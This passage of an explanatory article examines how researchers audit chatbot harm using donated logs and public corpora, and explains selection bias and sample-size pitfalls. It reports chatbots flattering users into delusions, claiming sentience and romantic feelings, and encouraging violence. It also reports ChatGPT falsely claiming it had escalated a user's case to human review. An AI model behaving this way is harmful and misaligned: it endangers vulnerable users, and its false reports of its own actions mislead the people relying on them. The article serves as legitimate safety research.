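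A collection can only include people who used the service it recorded. WildChat's chatbots were on Hugging Face, so Gupta and colleagues expect its users to be more technically skilled than most. The chatbots were also free, required no account, and didn't have ChatGPT's usual limits, which may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people looking for prohibited content.

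*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares WildChat with the logs of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, sampled at random within each level of activity. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Huge numbers of WildChat's later prompts follow identical templates for tasks such as translation, as if software rather than people had sent them.

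People also have to hear about a study. Moore and colleagues found participants through a support group, a private social media site, public announcements and journalists. Someone who never connected their troubles with a chatbot would have had little reason to respond. Voncken advertised on one company's intranet and on Instagram. About two thirds of the respondents were men, and two thirds were aged 18 to 35.

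Many people who hear about a study don't donate their data, even if they say they would. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% were willing to donate, but only a third of those managed it. People who trusted researchers were more likely to agree and more likely to finish. This could matter a great deal in an audit of delusional conversations. Three of the 19 people in the Stanford logs felt that someone was watching them, and others with the same fear may have refused to send their chats to a university.

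Stated willingness to donate is a poor guide to who ends up in a dataset. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), 91.7% of Swiss participants agreed to donate their political conversations with a chatbot. The researchers stored nothing, though participants didn't know this, so the study measured how many people would agree to donate but not how many would complete a real donation.

Donors may then choose which chats to hand over, as the Character.AI donors did, or delete some before exporting the rest. The collection method can also exclude chats. In Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*, researchers at New York University point out that browser tools can hardly capture anything from phones, so an audit that relied on such a tool would miss people who talk to a chatbot on their phones in bed at night.

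Finally, researchers discard some of what they receive. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, so InVivoGPT contains no occasional users. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 remaining logs contain delusions because they were selected that way. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 677,000 WildChat conversations because they seemed to come from shared networks. One of their rules excluded any IP address with more than 161 conversations, which probably removed some very heavy individual users too.

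### People who know they are being recorded

The observer effect is the change in people's behaviour when they know that someone is recording them. Karnam and colleagues raise it as an objection to WildChat. WildChat's users agreed to publication before they typed anything, unlike people who donate old chats.

Being observed can change people's behaviour a lot in other settings. *Who Is in the Room* (2026), a study of AI recording in children's emergency care, cites research in which clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times when not. But in *How we browse* (2021), which tracked people's web browsing for two weeks, only 2 of 31 participants said they had changed their behaviour. The researchers also compared activity in the first and second weeks, expecting people to become less conscious of the tracking. This comparison would miss anyone who changed their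 behaviour on the first day and kept it that way for both weeks.

A longer record from before the study gives a better baseline. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Observer Effect in Social Media Use*, studied more than 300 Facebook users who shared an average of 82 months of activity from before they enrolled and 5 months from after. They estimated each person's expected Facebook use and measured how their actual use differed. An auditor could do the same with ChatGPT by asking donors for a second export several months after the first.

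Recording could make chatbot users either less or more willing to raise sensitive subjects. One person might keep a health worry out of a recorded chat, while another might use WildChat for sexual stories they don't want on their own account. Recording affects what people ask much more than how the assistant answers a given request, because the model usually receives no indication that researchers will read the exchange.

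### How selection changes a percentage

Suppose an assistant has a million users and seriously harms 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. Suppose also that 5% of the harmed users donate their chats, but only 0.1% of the others do. Researchers would then receive chats from 50 harmed users and 999 others. About 4.8% of the donors would have been seriously harmed, nearly 50 times the true rate.

In general, if p is the share of users harmed and r is how many times as likely they are to donate as everyone else:

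share of donors harmed = r × p / (r × p + 1 − p)

An auditor sees only the result on the left. The same 4.8% could come from very different populations:

| Harmed users' likelihood of donating, compared with other users | Share of all users harmed, if 4.8% of donors were |
|---|---|
| 50 times as high | 0.1% |
| 10 times as high | 0.5% |
| The same | 4.8% |
| One tenth as high | About 33% |

Collecting ten times as many donors would make the 4.8% more precise, but it wouldn't tell the auditor which row applies.

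Harmed users may well be less likely to donate. Someone who spent months believing that a chatbot loved them may be too ashamed to show anyone the messages. If the 1,000 harmed users in the example were a tenth as likely to donate as the others, researchers could expect 0.1 harmed users among about 1,000 donors. They would probably receive no transcripts from harmed users and might conclude that the assistant was safe.

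Death can also keep people out of a sample. One person in the Stanford collection died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Researchers can study such a log only if someone else has access to it and decides to share it, so they are likely to miss people who lived alone or whose relatives never learned about the chats.

### Many messages from few people

The Stanford collection has 391,562 messages from only 19 people. Messages from one person's log tend to resemble each other because the user keeps returning to the same subjects and the assistant may remember earlier conversations. The within-person correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two messages from the same log are no more alike than two from different logs, and 1 if all messages from a log are the same in the respect being measured.

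The effective sample size is the number of independent messages that would give an equally precise estimate. For N messages, with an average of m per person and a within-person correlation of ρ:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Each person in the collection has about 20,609 messages on average. If messages from the same person have a modest correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is the total number of messages divided by about 1,031. The whole collection of 391,562 messages then provides roughly as much information as 380 independent messages. If an assistant did something in 20% of messages, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points if all the messages were independent.

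Longer logs from the same 19 people would barely help. With a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size can never exceed 19 ÷ 0.05, or 380. Adding another 19 people would double that limit. For behaviours that fill some logs and hardly appear in others, such as declarations of love, the correlation could easily be 0.2, which would lower the limit for 19 people to 95.

The formula also assumes that everyone contributed equally, but one log contains 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total. For a percentage calculated over all messages, this imbalance alone lowers the effective sample size to about 160 or less, even with a correlation of 0.05. Moore and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over participants and by treating each person's messages as a group when they calculated uncertainty. Their error bars still cover only the variation among people like these 19, not the difference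 between them and everyone else.

A small number of people can change what WildChat as a whole appears to be used for. Gupta and colleagues used a model to label fiction in its English conversations and found it in 195,271 of them, or 34%. On 300 conversations that the researchers had read themselves, 97% of the model's fiction labels were correct, and the model found 94% of the fiction.

In WildChat, 2% of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The researchers estimate that about 10,000 people asked for fiction, so roughly 200 of them produced over 150,000 conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. The 34% figure describes the corpus, while 7.1% is closer to what a typical WildChat user wanted.

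Automatic filters labelled 94,870 English conversations in WildChat as toxic, and 67,744 of these (71%) involved fiction. An auditor looking for harmful replies who reported WildChat's toxic share as a fact about ChatGPT would mostly be counting stories, many of them possibly written for the same few hundred people.

Heavy users' habits also tend to last. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed little over six months, and that the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. The user base as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. If flattery became more common in a public corpus, an auditor would need to check whether the assistant had changed or different people had started using it.

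### When an audit finds nothing

If a behaviour never appears in n randomly chosen conversations, an auditor can be 95% confident that its true rate, p, is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" follows from the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If an auditor found no encouragement of self-harm in 10,000 random conversations, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about 0.03%.

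The rule of three fails for donated conversations because donors may have held back the ones an audit is looking for. If they withheld nine out of ten conversations in which an assistant encouraged self-harm, finding none in 10,000 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.3%. If they withheld all of them, finding none would put no upper limit on the true rate.

The result is weaker still if many of the conversations came from the same people. If 20 people produced all 10,000, the auditor would know only that those 20 didn't encounter the behaviour in the conversations, and it could still affect up to about 15% of users. Even that limit assumes the 20 people are a random sample of users.

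### Comparing several corpora

Auditors can compare collections of transcripts from people who took part for different reasons. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) does this with 4.3 million conversations from three corpora and states the selection problem in each. WildChat draws on people who sought out a free service, LMSYS-Chat-1M on visitors to a site for comparing models, and ShareChat on people who made their conversations public.

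Zu used a model to look for political content in users' messages and found it in 3.3% of WildChat conversations, 3.9% of LMSYS conversations and 18.7% of ShareChat conversations. Zu suggests that people are more likely to share conversations that are interesting, useful to others or expressive of their identity. Users took a position in 27.8% of the political conversations in ShareChat, compared with 8.2% in WildChat. An auditor who used only ShareChat would probably overestimate how often people discuss politics with assistants, and how often they state an opinion when they do.

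Some findings held in all three corpora. Users mostly wanted practical help, and 89.5% of political messages across the corpora asked for information, help with writing, or work on a document. Because the three corpora select people differently, their agreement is better evidence than a larger sample from any one of them. They could still share a bias, because none contains private conversations from people who never agreed to share anything.

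Corpora can also agree because of the way researchers count. In every corpus, longer conversations were more often political. In WildChat, the share rose from 2.6% of conversations with one user message to 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Zu counted a conversation as political if any message in it was, so longer conversations had more chances to qualify. If every message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, about 25% of conversations with eleven messages would count. The rise therefore may not show, as Zu suggests, that people use assistants to work through political problems.

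### Weights, surveys and random panels

Weighting corrects a sample by making under-represented groups count for more. It works poorly when a group is nearly absent. Only four of InVivoGPT's 300 donors were 65 or older. If people that age made up 10% of ChatGPT's users, each of the four would have to count seven and a half times, and together they would determine a tenth of the result. Public corpora seldom record age or gender, so auditors usually cannot weight by either.

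Even with plenty of donors in every group, weighting assumes that donors resemble non-donors of the same age, gender and so on. The New York University researchers warn that willing donors may be a "peculiar sample" in ways nobody can measure directly. They want companies to make donation easier because they found that simpler procedures produce better samples.

A survey can reveal some of the differences between people who donate their chats and people who decline. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends giving questionnaires to both groups. Suppose 3,000 users answer a survey and 30 report that a chatbot harmed them. Half of those 30 donate their chats, as do 10% of the other 2,970. People who reported harm would then make up 15 of 312 donors, or 4.8%, but only 1% of those surveyed. The auditor would know that they were five times as likely to donate and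 could give their chats a fifth of the weight given to other donors' chats.

This correction depends on who answers the survey and how accurately they answer. People in crisis may not answer it, and someone who still believes a delusion won't report it as harm. The auditor also has to link each person's answers to their decision about donating. To protect donors' privacy, Voncken did not link answers to logs, and compared 24 survey respondents with 24 uploaded histories as groups. The two groups had similar numbers of sessions per day, but paragraph-length prompts were about 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the logs. Without the link, nobody can tell whether people misjudged their own prompts or the two groups wrote differently.

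Researchers can also invite people at random from a whole population. This removes the bias in who hears about the study, but not the bias in who agrees. If 27% of those invited donate and 1% of the donors had a harmful conversation, the rate among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.27% to 73.27%. The upper figure is implausible for serious harm, but an auditor can exclude it only by assuming something about the people who refused. A random panel is also inefficient for studying rare harm. If an assistant harmed 0.1% of users, 3,000 donors would include about three people it had harmed.

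### Which conclusions survive

One genuine, complete transcript is enough to show that a behaviour occurs, even when people choose which transcripts to share. That selection can still hide a behaviour or make it look more common than it is. Outside evidence can support a transcript. For some of the Stanford logs, journalists had investigated and confirmed the events that people described to the chatbot.

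A user's reasons for sharing a complete conversation also don't change the order of events within it, such as whether an assistant praised a theory before the user began to believe it. But praise coming first in one conversation doesn't show that praise usually leads to delusion. Every log in the Stanford sample contains delusions, so auditors need a comparison group to learn whether the assistants flattered these users more than others. Zhao, Magu and colleagues describe case-control studies, in which researchers use a separate measure, such as a clinical assessment, to identify people with and without a condition, and then compare their earlier histories.

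Comparisons between assistants can still be roughly accurate if selection affects both in the same way. Suppose assistant A harms 0.2% of its users and assistant B harms 0.1%, and harmed users of both are 50 times as likely to donate transcripts as other users. About 9.1% of A's donors and 4.8% of B's would have suffered harm. Both figures greatly overstate the harm rates, but they correctly show that A is about twice as harmful as B. Suppose instead that both assistants harm 0.1% of their users, but news coverage of A makes its harmed users 100 times as likely to donate as its other users, while the ratio for B stays at 50. The donor figures would again be 9.1% and 4.8%, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that A is more harmful.

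Comparing one corpus with itself shortly before and after an event is often safer. Zu compared WildChat conversations from before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election. Among political conversations by US users, the share in which the user took a position jumped by 8.5 percentage points. Among users elsewhere, the change was small enough to be chance. WildChat's users were atypical both before and after the call, but this would bias the comparison only if the mix of users had changed at the same moment. Zu found no sudden change in the number of conversations, their length, their language or the models used.

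The election falls in the period that Hicke and Tomlinson excluded because of templated prompts. But for those prompts to explain Zu's result, they would have had to become more opinionated just as the news broke, and only in the United States. An auditor could use the same method to test whether an assistant became more flattering after an update, if the corpus records exact dates and the update did not attract new users.

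## What have people harmed by chatbots shown by sharing their logs?

People who believe a chatbot harmed them have given their logs to researchers, journalists and lawyers. These logs can't show how common such harm is, but they contain long exchanges with people in crisis. *DelusionEval* (2026) points out that general chat datasets don't capture such exchanges.

### The people behind the Stanford logs

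The Stanford logs contain 391,562 messages from 19 people and came mainly through a public survey and the Human Line Project's support community. Allan Brooks, whose own conversation with ChatGPT had made the news, also helped Moore and colleagues reach participants.

Members of a support group may compare stories, which could change how they remember their experience but not the messages they had already exchanged with the chatbot. The researchers interviewed many participants separately, and the participants' accounts matched the logs.

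The researchers found sycophancy and delusions in both the GPT-5 chats and the more numerous GPT-4o chats, but didn't have enough data to compare the two models. OpenAI supported the study with a gift, and OpenAI and Google provided free use of their models.

About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and about half involved the idea that AI is sentient. Six people developed rituals. Some participants wrote elaborate messages to carry "their" chatbot's memory into a new session and check that it was still the same chatbot.

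*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had similar experiences. They often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or grand theories. Some lost sleep or money, or damaged their relationships, which a chat log may not record. Psychiatrists who reviewed news reports of 17 cases saw that some also progressed from practical use to fixation, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). These accounts may not be independent of the Stanford logs, since journalists had covered some of the Stanford participants.

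### What the chatbots wrote

On average across participants, 15.5% of a user's messages expressed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. By Moore and colleagues' definition, chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. The most common form, in 36.3% of chatbot messages, was a summary that reflected the user's words back to them. Good listeners do this too, so the 70% includes much that would be harmless in another conversation. The researchers were more concerned that chatbots often combined rephrasing and extending an idea with telling the user that they were unique and that the idea had enormous implications.

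All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual odds. Romantic messages come in long runs, which probably explains part of the increase, since any one of them is likely to have others nearby.

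In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 logs to study whether users or chatbots drove the delusions. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of all their messages, and users in 15.3% of theirs. Chatbots could have the higher rate even if they only followed the users' lead, so the researchers also looked at the order of messages. They built a statistical model in which each side's delusional messages could make the other side's more likely, with an effect that faded over time. This model fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user.

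In the fitted model, users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots influenced users for longer. A chatbot's earlier messages also strongly influenced its later ones, so it could keep returning to a delusion after the user had stopped mentioning it.

The better fit means that the chatbot's earlier messages help predict what the user writes next, but this does not prove that they caused it. If a man's condition worsens because he has stopped sleeping, and the chatbot mirrors what he writes, its messages will reflect his decline. They may then help predict his next message even though they did not contribute to the decline.

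### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages and violent thoughts about others in 82. The table shows the percentage of these messages that received each kind of response from the chatbot within the next three messages. One message could receive several kinds, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
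|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings behind them | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act or, for self-harm, pointed to outside help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

An early preprint of the study gives the share of violent messages that the chatbot encouraged as 17% in one place and 33.3% elsewhere. The researchers' summary of the published paper gives only 33.3%.

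The chatbots discouraged self-harm far more often than they discouraged violence. In one log, a man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot accepted both his delusion and his plan for revenge, suggesting that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, do it with her beside him.

The 33.3% is much less certain than this example. It corresponds to about 27 messages, most of which could have come from a few people. A reply could also count twice if the user had sent two violent messages shortly before it. Gemini alone labelled most of the replies, and most of its flags for this behaviour were wrong in the validation check, so the true share could be well below a third.

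Acknowledging someone's feelings is not a failure in itself. Moore and colleagues cite clinical evidence that talking about suicidal or violent thoughts can help. The table's first row would count both a chatbot that offers only sympathy and one that says "that sounds unbearable" and then helps the user call someone, although these are quite different responses.

### Why some conversations lasted longer

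Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so much of the data came from a small number of very long conversations. To see what preceded long exchanges, Moore and colleagues counted how many messages followed each one in its conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after chatbots claimed to be sentient or made false claims about their abilities.

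These figures can't establish whether a chatbot's declarations of love keep people talking. Suppose one person exchanges 20 messages with a chatbot about a recipe, and another exchanges 1,000, with a declaration of love halfway through. At the halfway point, 10 messages remain in the first conversation and 500 in the second. The declaration would predict that many more messages follow, even if the second person had always intended to talk all night. The researchers adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came, but that wouldn't remove the difference here because both messages come halfway through.

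People might also become attached because they have been talking for hours, or loneliness might lead to both attachment and long conversations. Moore and colleagues allow for influence in either direction in their abstract, but they write in the preprint's conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which is more than their analysis supports.

An experiment could remove romantic language and claims of sentience from a chatbot's replies to a random group of users and measure whether they talked less. That would be easier to justify than exposing vulnerable people to more of these messages. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop producing them. A company could accept this advice without evidence about conversation length, because a chatbot that claims to have feelings may mislead people even in a short conversation.

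### Allan Brooks and the million-word conversation

Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Toronto, spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Their conversation lasted 300 hours and exceeded a million words, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam.

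Brooks kept checking whether his discovery was real, and ChatGPT assured him more than 50 times that it was, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who reviewed his case for a psychiatry podcast. Someone who read only ChatGPT's messages might think it was humouring a man with no doubts. Brooks eventually broke free with help from Google's Gemini, which had not been agreeing with him for weeks as ChatGPT had.

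Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full log with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened once Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion. Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to know immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT replied that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had also raised one itself. A few hours later, it wrote that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

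None of this had any basis. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he told Nolan that ChatGPT was so convincing he wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. This may help explain why the Stanford researchers often disagreed about when a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

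Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, and Adler read those emails too. Brooks reported severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. After he objected, he received general advice about the model's errors, and a third attempt brought no sign that anyone had understood his report. A chat export would have included ChatGPT's false promise of human review, but not the support team's inadequate replies. OpenAI employs people to read disturbing chats, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that this small team can't keep up.

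Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI therefore could have detected that the model was validating him too much, though Adler says the signal did not reach the rest of its safety process. The log doesn't record which checks the company ran, so it can't show on its own what OpenAI's systems detected at the time.

### What the Raine filings disclosed

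Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT for months, and his family sued OpenAI. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of technology, summarises the court filings' account of his conversations. He began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and later confided in it. According to the filings, ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to his family, kept the conversations going as the warning signs grew clearer, and mentioned suicide six times as often as he did.

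The public filings quote only portions of the conversations, and the family's lawyers chose passages that support their case. The Center advised those lawyers as an expert consultant and argues that ChatGPT contributed to the death. If the quotations are accurate, they show that ChatGPT wrote those passages, but they can't show what it usually wrote to him. OpenAI could quote other passages in its defence, and a reader would need the whole log to weigh the two selections.

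Even the count of mentions is hard to interpret without the text. If Adam raised the subject once, ChatGPT might mention suicide several times in a paragraph urging him to call a suicide hotline, or just as many times in a paragraph discussing methods. An auditor would have to separate the mentions that steered him towards help from those that did not, and check whether the proportion changed over the months.

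Lawsuits can reveal logs that no donation study would have obtained, including those of people who have died. But few families sue, and the cases lawyers take are likely to be unusually serious or well documented. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included delusions, addiction and suicide.

### How companion chatbots answer distress

Most people who confide in a chatbot never end up in a lawsuit or a support group. *When Chatbots Accommodate*, by Chu, Wu and colleagues, studied conversations donated by users who had not been recruited for having suffered harm. The researchers started with 553 transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. After they removed fictional role-play and very short chats, 145 remained, of which 98 were from Character.AI and 47 from Replika.

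The filter was reasonable for a study of sincere distress, but it removed four fifths of the Character.AI transcripts. It might also have removed the early stages of a case like that of the Stanford participant whose fiction writing turned into a delusion.

For each product, the researchers estimated how likely the chatbot was to give each of seven kinds of reply, depending on what the user had just expressed. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that finds the scoring system that would best explain the observed replies. Overall, the method's estimates predicted replies in unseen conversations about as well as simple frequencies did. The estimates therefore describe how the chatbots tended to respond, not what the companies intended.

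The researchers also analysed a controlled study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. It ran on GPT-4.1, remembered earlier sessions and had only a minimal system prompt. When users expressed distress with no outside trigger, such as a general feeling of hopelessness, the chatbots responded differently:

| Chatbot | Source of conversations | Typical response to such distress |
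|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 386 from the controlled study | Mostly advice, then follow-up questions |
| Character.AI | 98 donated | No dominant kind of reply |
| Replika | 47 donated | Mostly follow-up questions |

GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice in these situations, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Character.AI was 11 points more likely than GPT-4.1 to validate the user's feelings without adding anything else. When users asked for help with a personal problem, the researchers found no reliable differences.

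These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the model. Donors chose which conversations to submit, while the controlled study recorded what its participants said each week. The donated chats came from commercial products, but the researchers' GPT-4.1 chatbot was not ChatGPT. Character.AI's responses may also look scattered because the data combine 112 characters, some of which might respond very consistently.

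The four-week study could track change over time better than the donated transcripts, which had only one or two conversations per person. GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask follow-up questions about this kind of distress, by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. It increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere, but seldom challenged what users said. The mix of distress and other subjects in users' messages stayed stable, so it does not explain the decline, though users might have disclosed more serious things within the same categories.

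A decline in follow-up questions is not necessarily harmful. By the fourth week, a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations may already have the answers, and a referral could be the right response. The researchers think that questions help people work through distress instead of dwelling on it, but the study measured only the chatbot's replies, not whether users got better or worse.

Some results for smaller groups also differed between products. GPT-4.1's replies to people with higher scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness contained fewer follow-up questions when something specific had upset them. Replika's replies to such people contained more questions when their distress had no outside trigger. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory because some groups were small. More transcripts are needed before concluding that one product treats vulnerable people better.

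### How the companies responded

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since used advice from mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and that ChatGPT now directed people to professional help and encouraged breaks during long sessions. OpenAI has acknowledged that safety features can become less reliable in long chats. Anthropic's Amanda Askell said chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have "wandered into absurd territory", according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025).

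Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. The change could reduce minors' exposure whatever the cause of the harm, but it would not help the adults in the Stanford study.

The shared logs can't show whether OpenAI's changes worked, because most of them predate the changes. Researchers would need logs from people who used the newer versions in similar circumstances, and those people might take months to recognise the harm and come forward. OpenAI has published its own evidence of improvement, but Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, warns that companies are more likely to publish findings that reflect well on them.

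### Could earlier illness explain the cases?

People with delusions have long built them around the technology of their day. Moore and colleagues cite a description from 1919 of patients who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires attached to their beds. ChatGPT has so many users that some would become delusional in any given month even if it had no effect on them, and some of those people would write to it about their beliefs. A person in a manic episode may sleep less and talk for hours, so a very long log could be a symptom of illness rather than its cause.

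Alex Taylor, who died in April 2025, had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with severe mood changes. He came to believe that he had contacted a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage his anger, then urged him to seek help. Police shot him the same day when, according to reports, he charged at them with a knife. OpenAI responded that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally amplify "existing, negative behavior", which implies that the problem began before the chat.

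Brooks had no history of mental illness, so a known illness can't explain every case, though he may have had a vulnerability that nobody had noticed. The Stanford study provides little evidence on this because it did not collect diagnoses or measure participants' mental health before they started using chatbots.

Earlier illness and a chatbot's behaviour can both contribute to the harm. Dohnány and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable person's way of thinking reinforce each other and deepen the person's isolation. If they are right, someone might be at risk for years and become seriously ill only after a chatbot has agreed with them for weeks. Mehta and colleagues found that users and chatbots influenced each other, which fits this account but would also fit a chatbot that prolonged delusions without starting any.

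Whether a user was already ill matters for judging whether a chatbot caused the illness, but much less for judging whether its replies were acceptable. An assistant that tells a man his plan for revenge is justified has failed him whether or not he was already ill, and the reply may be even more dangerous if he was. Companies can expect people with psychotic disorders to use a product this popular, so they have reason to test for such conversations in advance.

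A case-control study could help estimate how much chatbots add to the risk, and medical records could supply part of the evidence. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. But everyone in that review was already a psychiatric patient, and case notes seldom include the chat.

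## What do large collections show about everyday use?

Most people ask an assistant for things like a cover letter, a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, and never have a conversation like Allan Brooks's. When the assistant fails them, it usually gets a fact wrong or does a slightly different job from the one they wanted. Such faults don't lead to lawsuits or support groups, so researchers look for them in large collections of ordinary conversations.

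### Failures that users did not point out

Potts and Sudhof searched for these faults in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. They sampled at random after removing conversations that were adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, and those in which the assistant refused immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. A failure was visible if the user corrected the assistant, complained or repeated the request, and invisible if the reply was wrong, off-target or inadequate and the user gave no sign of noticing. Claude found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%.

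| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed (the user caught some problems and missed others) | 5,557 | 9% |

The invisible share of failures, 79%, is high partly because the conversations were short. In 63% of them the user sent only one message, so they couldn't object to the answer in that conversation. Any failure there counts as invisible, even if the user opened a new chat to say the answer was wrong. Among longer conversations the invisible share was 50%, which is a better measure of how often people let a failure pass when they had a chance to object.

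Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation could have several. The table describes seven. The eighth, for failures that fit none of the others, applied to only ten conversations. The last column gives the kappa between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when both read the conversations themselves.

| Type | What happens | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and doesn't say so | .16 |
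| Silent mismatch | The assistant gives a plausible answer to a different question | .50 |
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty and the user accepts it | .51 |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from what the user wanted | .28 |
| Death spiral | The assistant keeps giving much the same reply despite corrections | .68 |
| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses an earlier statement without admitting it | .49 |
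| Partial recovery | Someone catches an error, but the user still doesn't get everything they needed | .28 |

The walkaway was the most common type, and the two models agreed on it least. They gave the same answer for only 49% of conversations. Their kappa rose to .81 when both worked from the same short report of signals, the method used for the published counts. But agreement based on a shared report doesn't show whether the user left disappointed, since someone who got a good recipe can also leave without another word.

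The researchers did not compare the final labels with human ones, so the 63% rests on Claude's judgments of the replies. It could be too high if Claude applied a stricter standard than the users did, or too low if Claude missed errors in subjects where it performs poorly.

A scripted test could have shown that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave wrong or off-target answers. But researchers need real users, either in collected conversations or in an experiment, to measure how often people noticed, because in a scripted test the evaluator also writes the user's reactions.

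### Why complaints and ratings miss them

Users have to know something is wrong before they can complain or click thumbs-down. In a confidence trap they don't know, and may even thank the assistant. The man in the blood-pressure example might have given the first reply a thumbs-up because it told him what he hoped to hear. A company that measured quality by complaints would then count a dangerous answer as a success. A monitor that detected only open dissatisfaction would find the 12% of failures that Potts and Sudhof counted as visible, and perhaps some of the mixed ones.

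WildChat has no thumbs-down ratings, so the study inferred users' reactions from their messages. Auditors could check the ratings directly with donated ChatGPT exports, which list the replies a person has rated. They would label the failed replies without looking at the ratings, then count how many had received a thumbs-down.

People question assistants fairly often. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges from ShareChat and WildChat in which a user responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. A language model assigned these labels, and a human reviewer confirmed about nine in ten of the cases it found, though nobody measured how many it missed. Many of the answers in the other 71.3% were presumably correct, and some users may have checked them elsewhere, so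 an unquestioned answer is not always a missed error.

A minority of conversations accounted for a disproportionate share of the questioning. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. This tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 5.2% of those that began with writing.

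Potts and Sudhof found a similar difference. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where code that doesn't run exposes the mistake, while silent mismatches were associated with creative writing. A company that fixed whatever drew the most complaints would probably improve its answers about code before its help with letters and stories, even if both failed equally often.

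### Whether newer models fail in the same way

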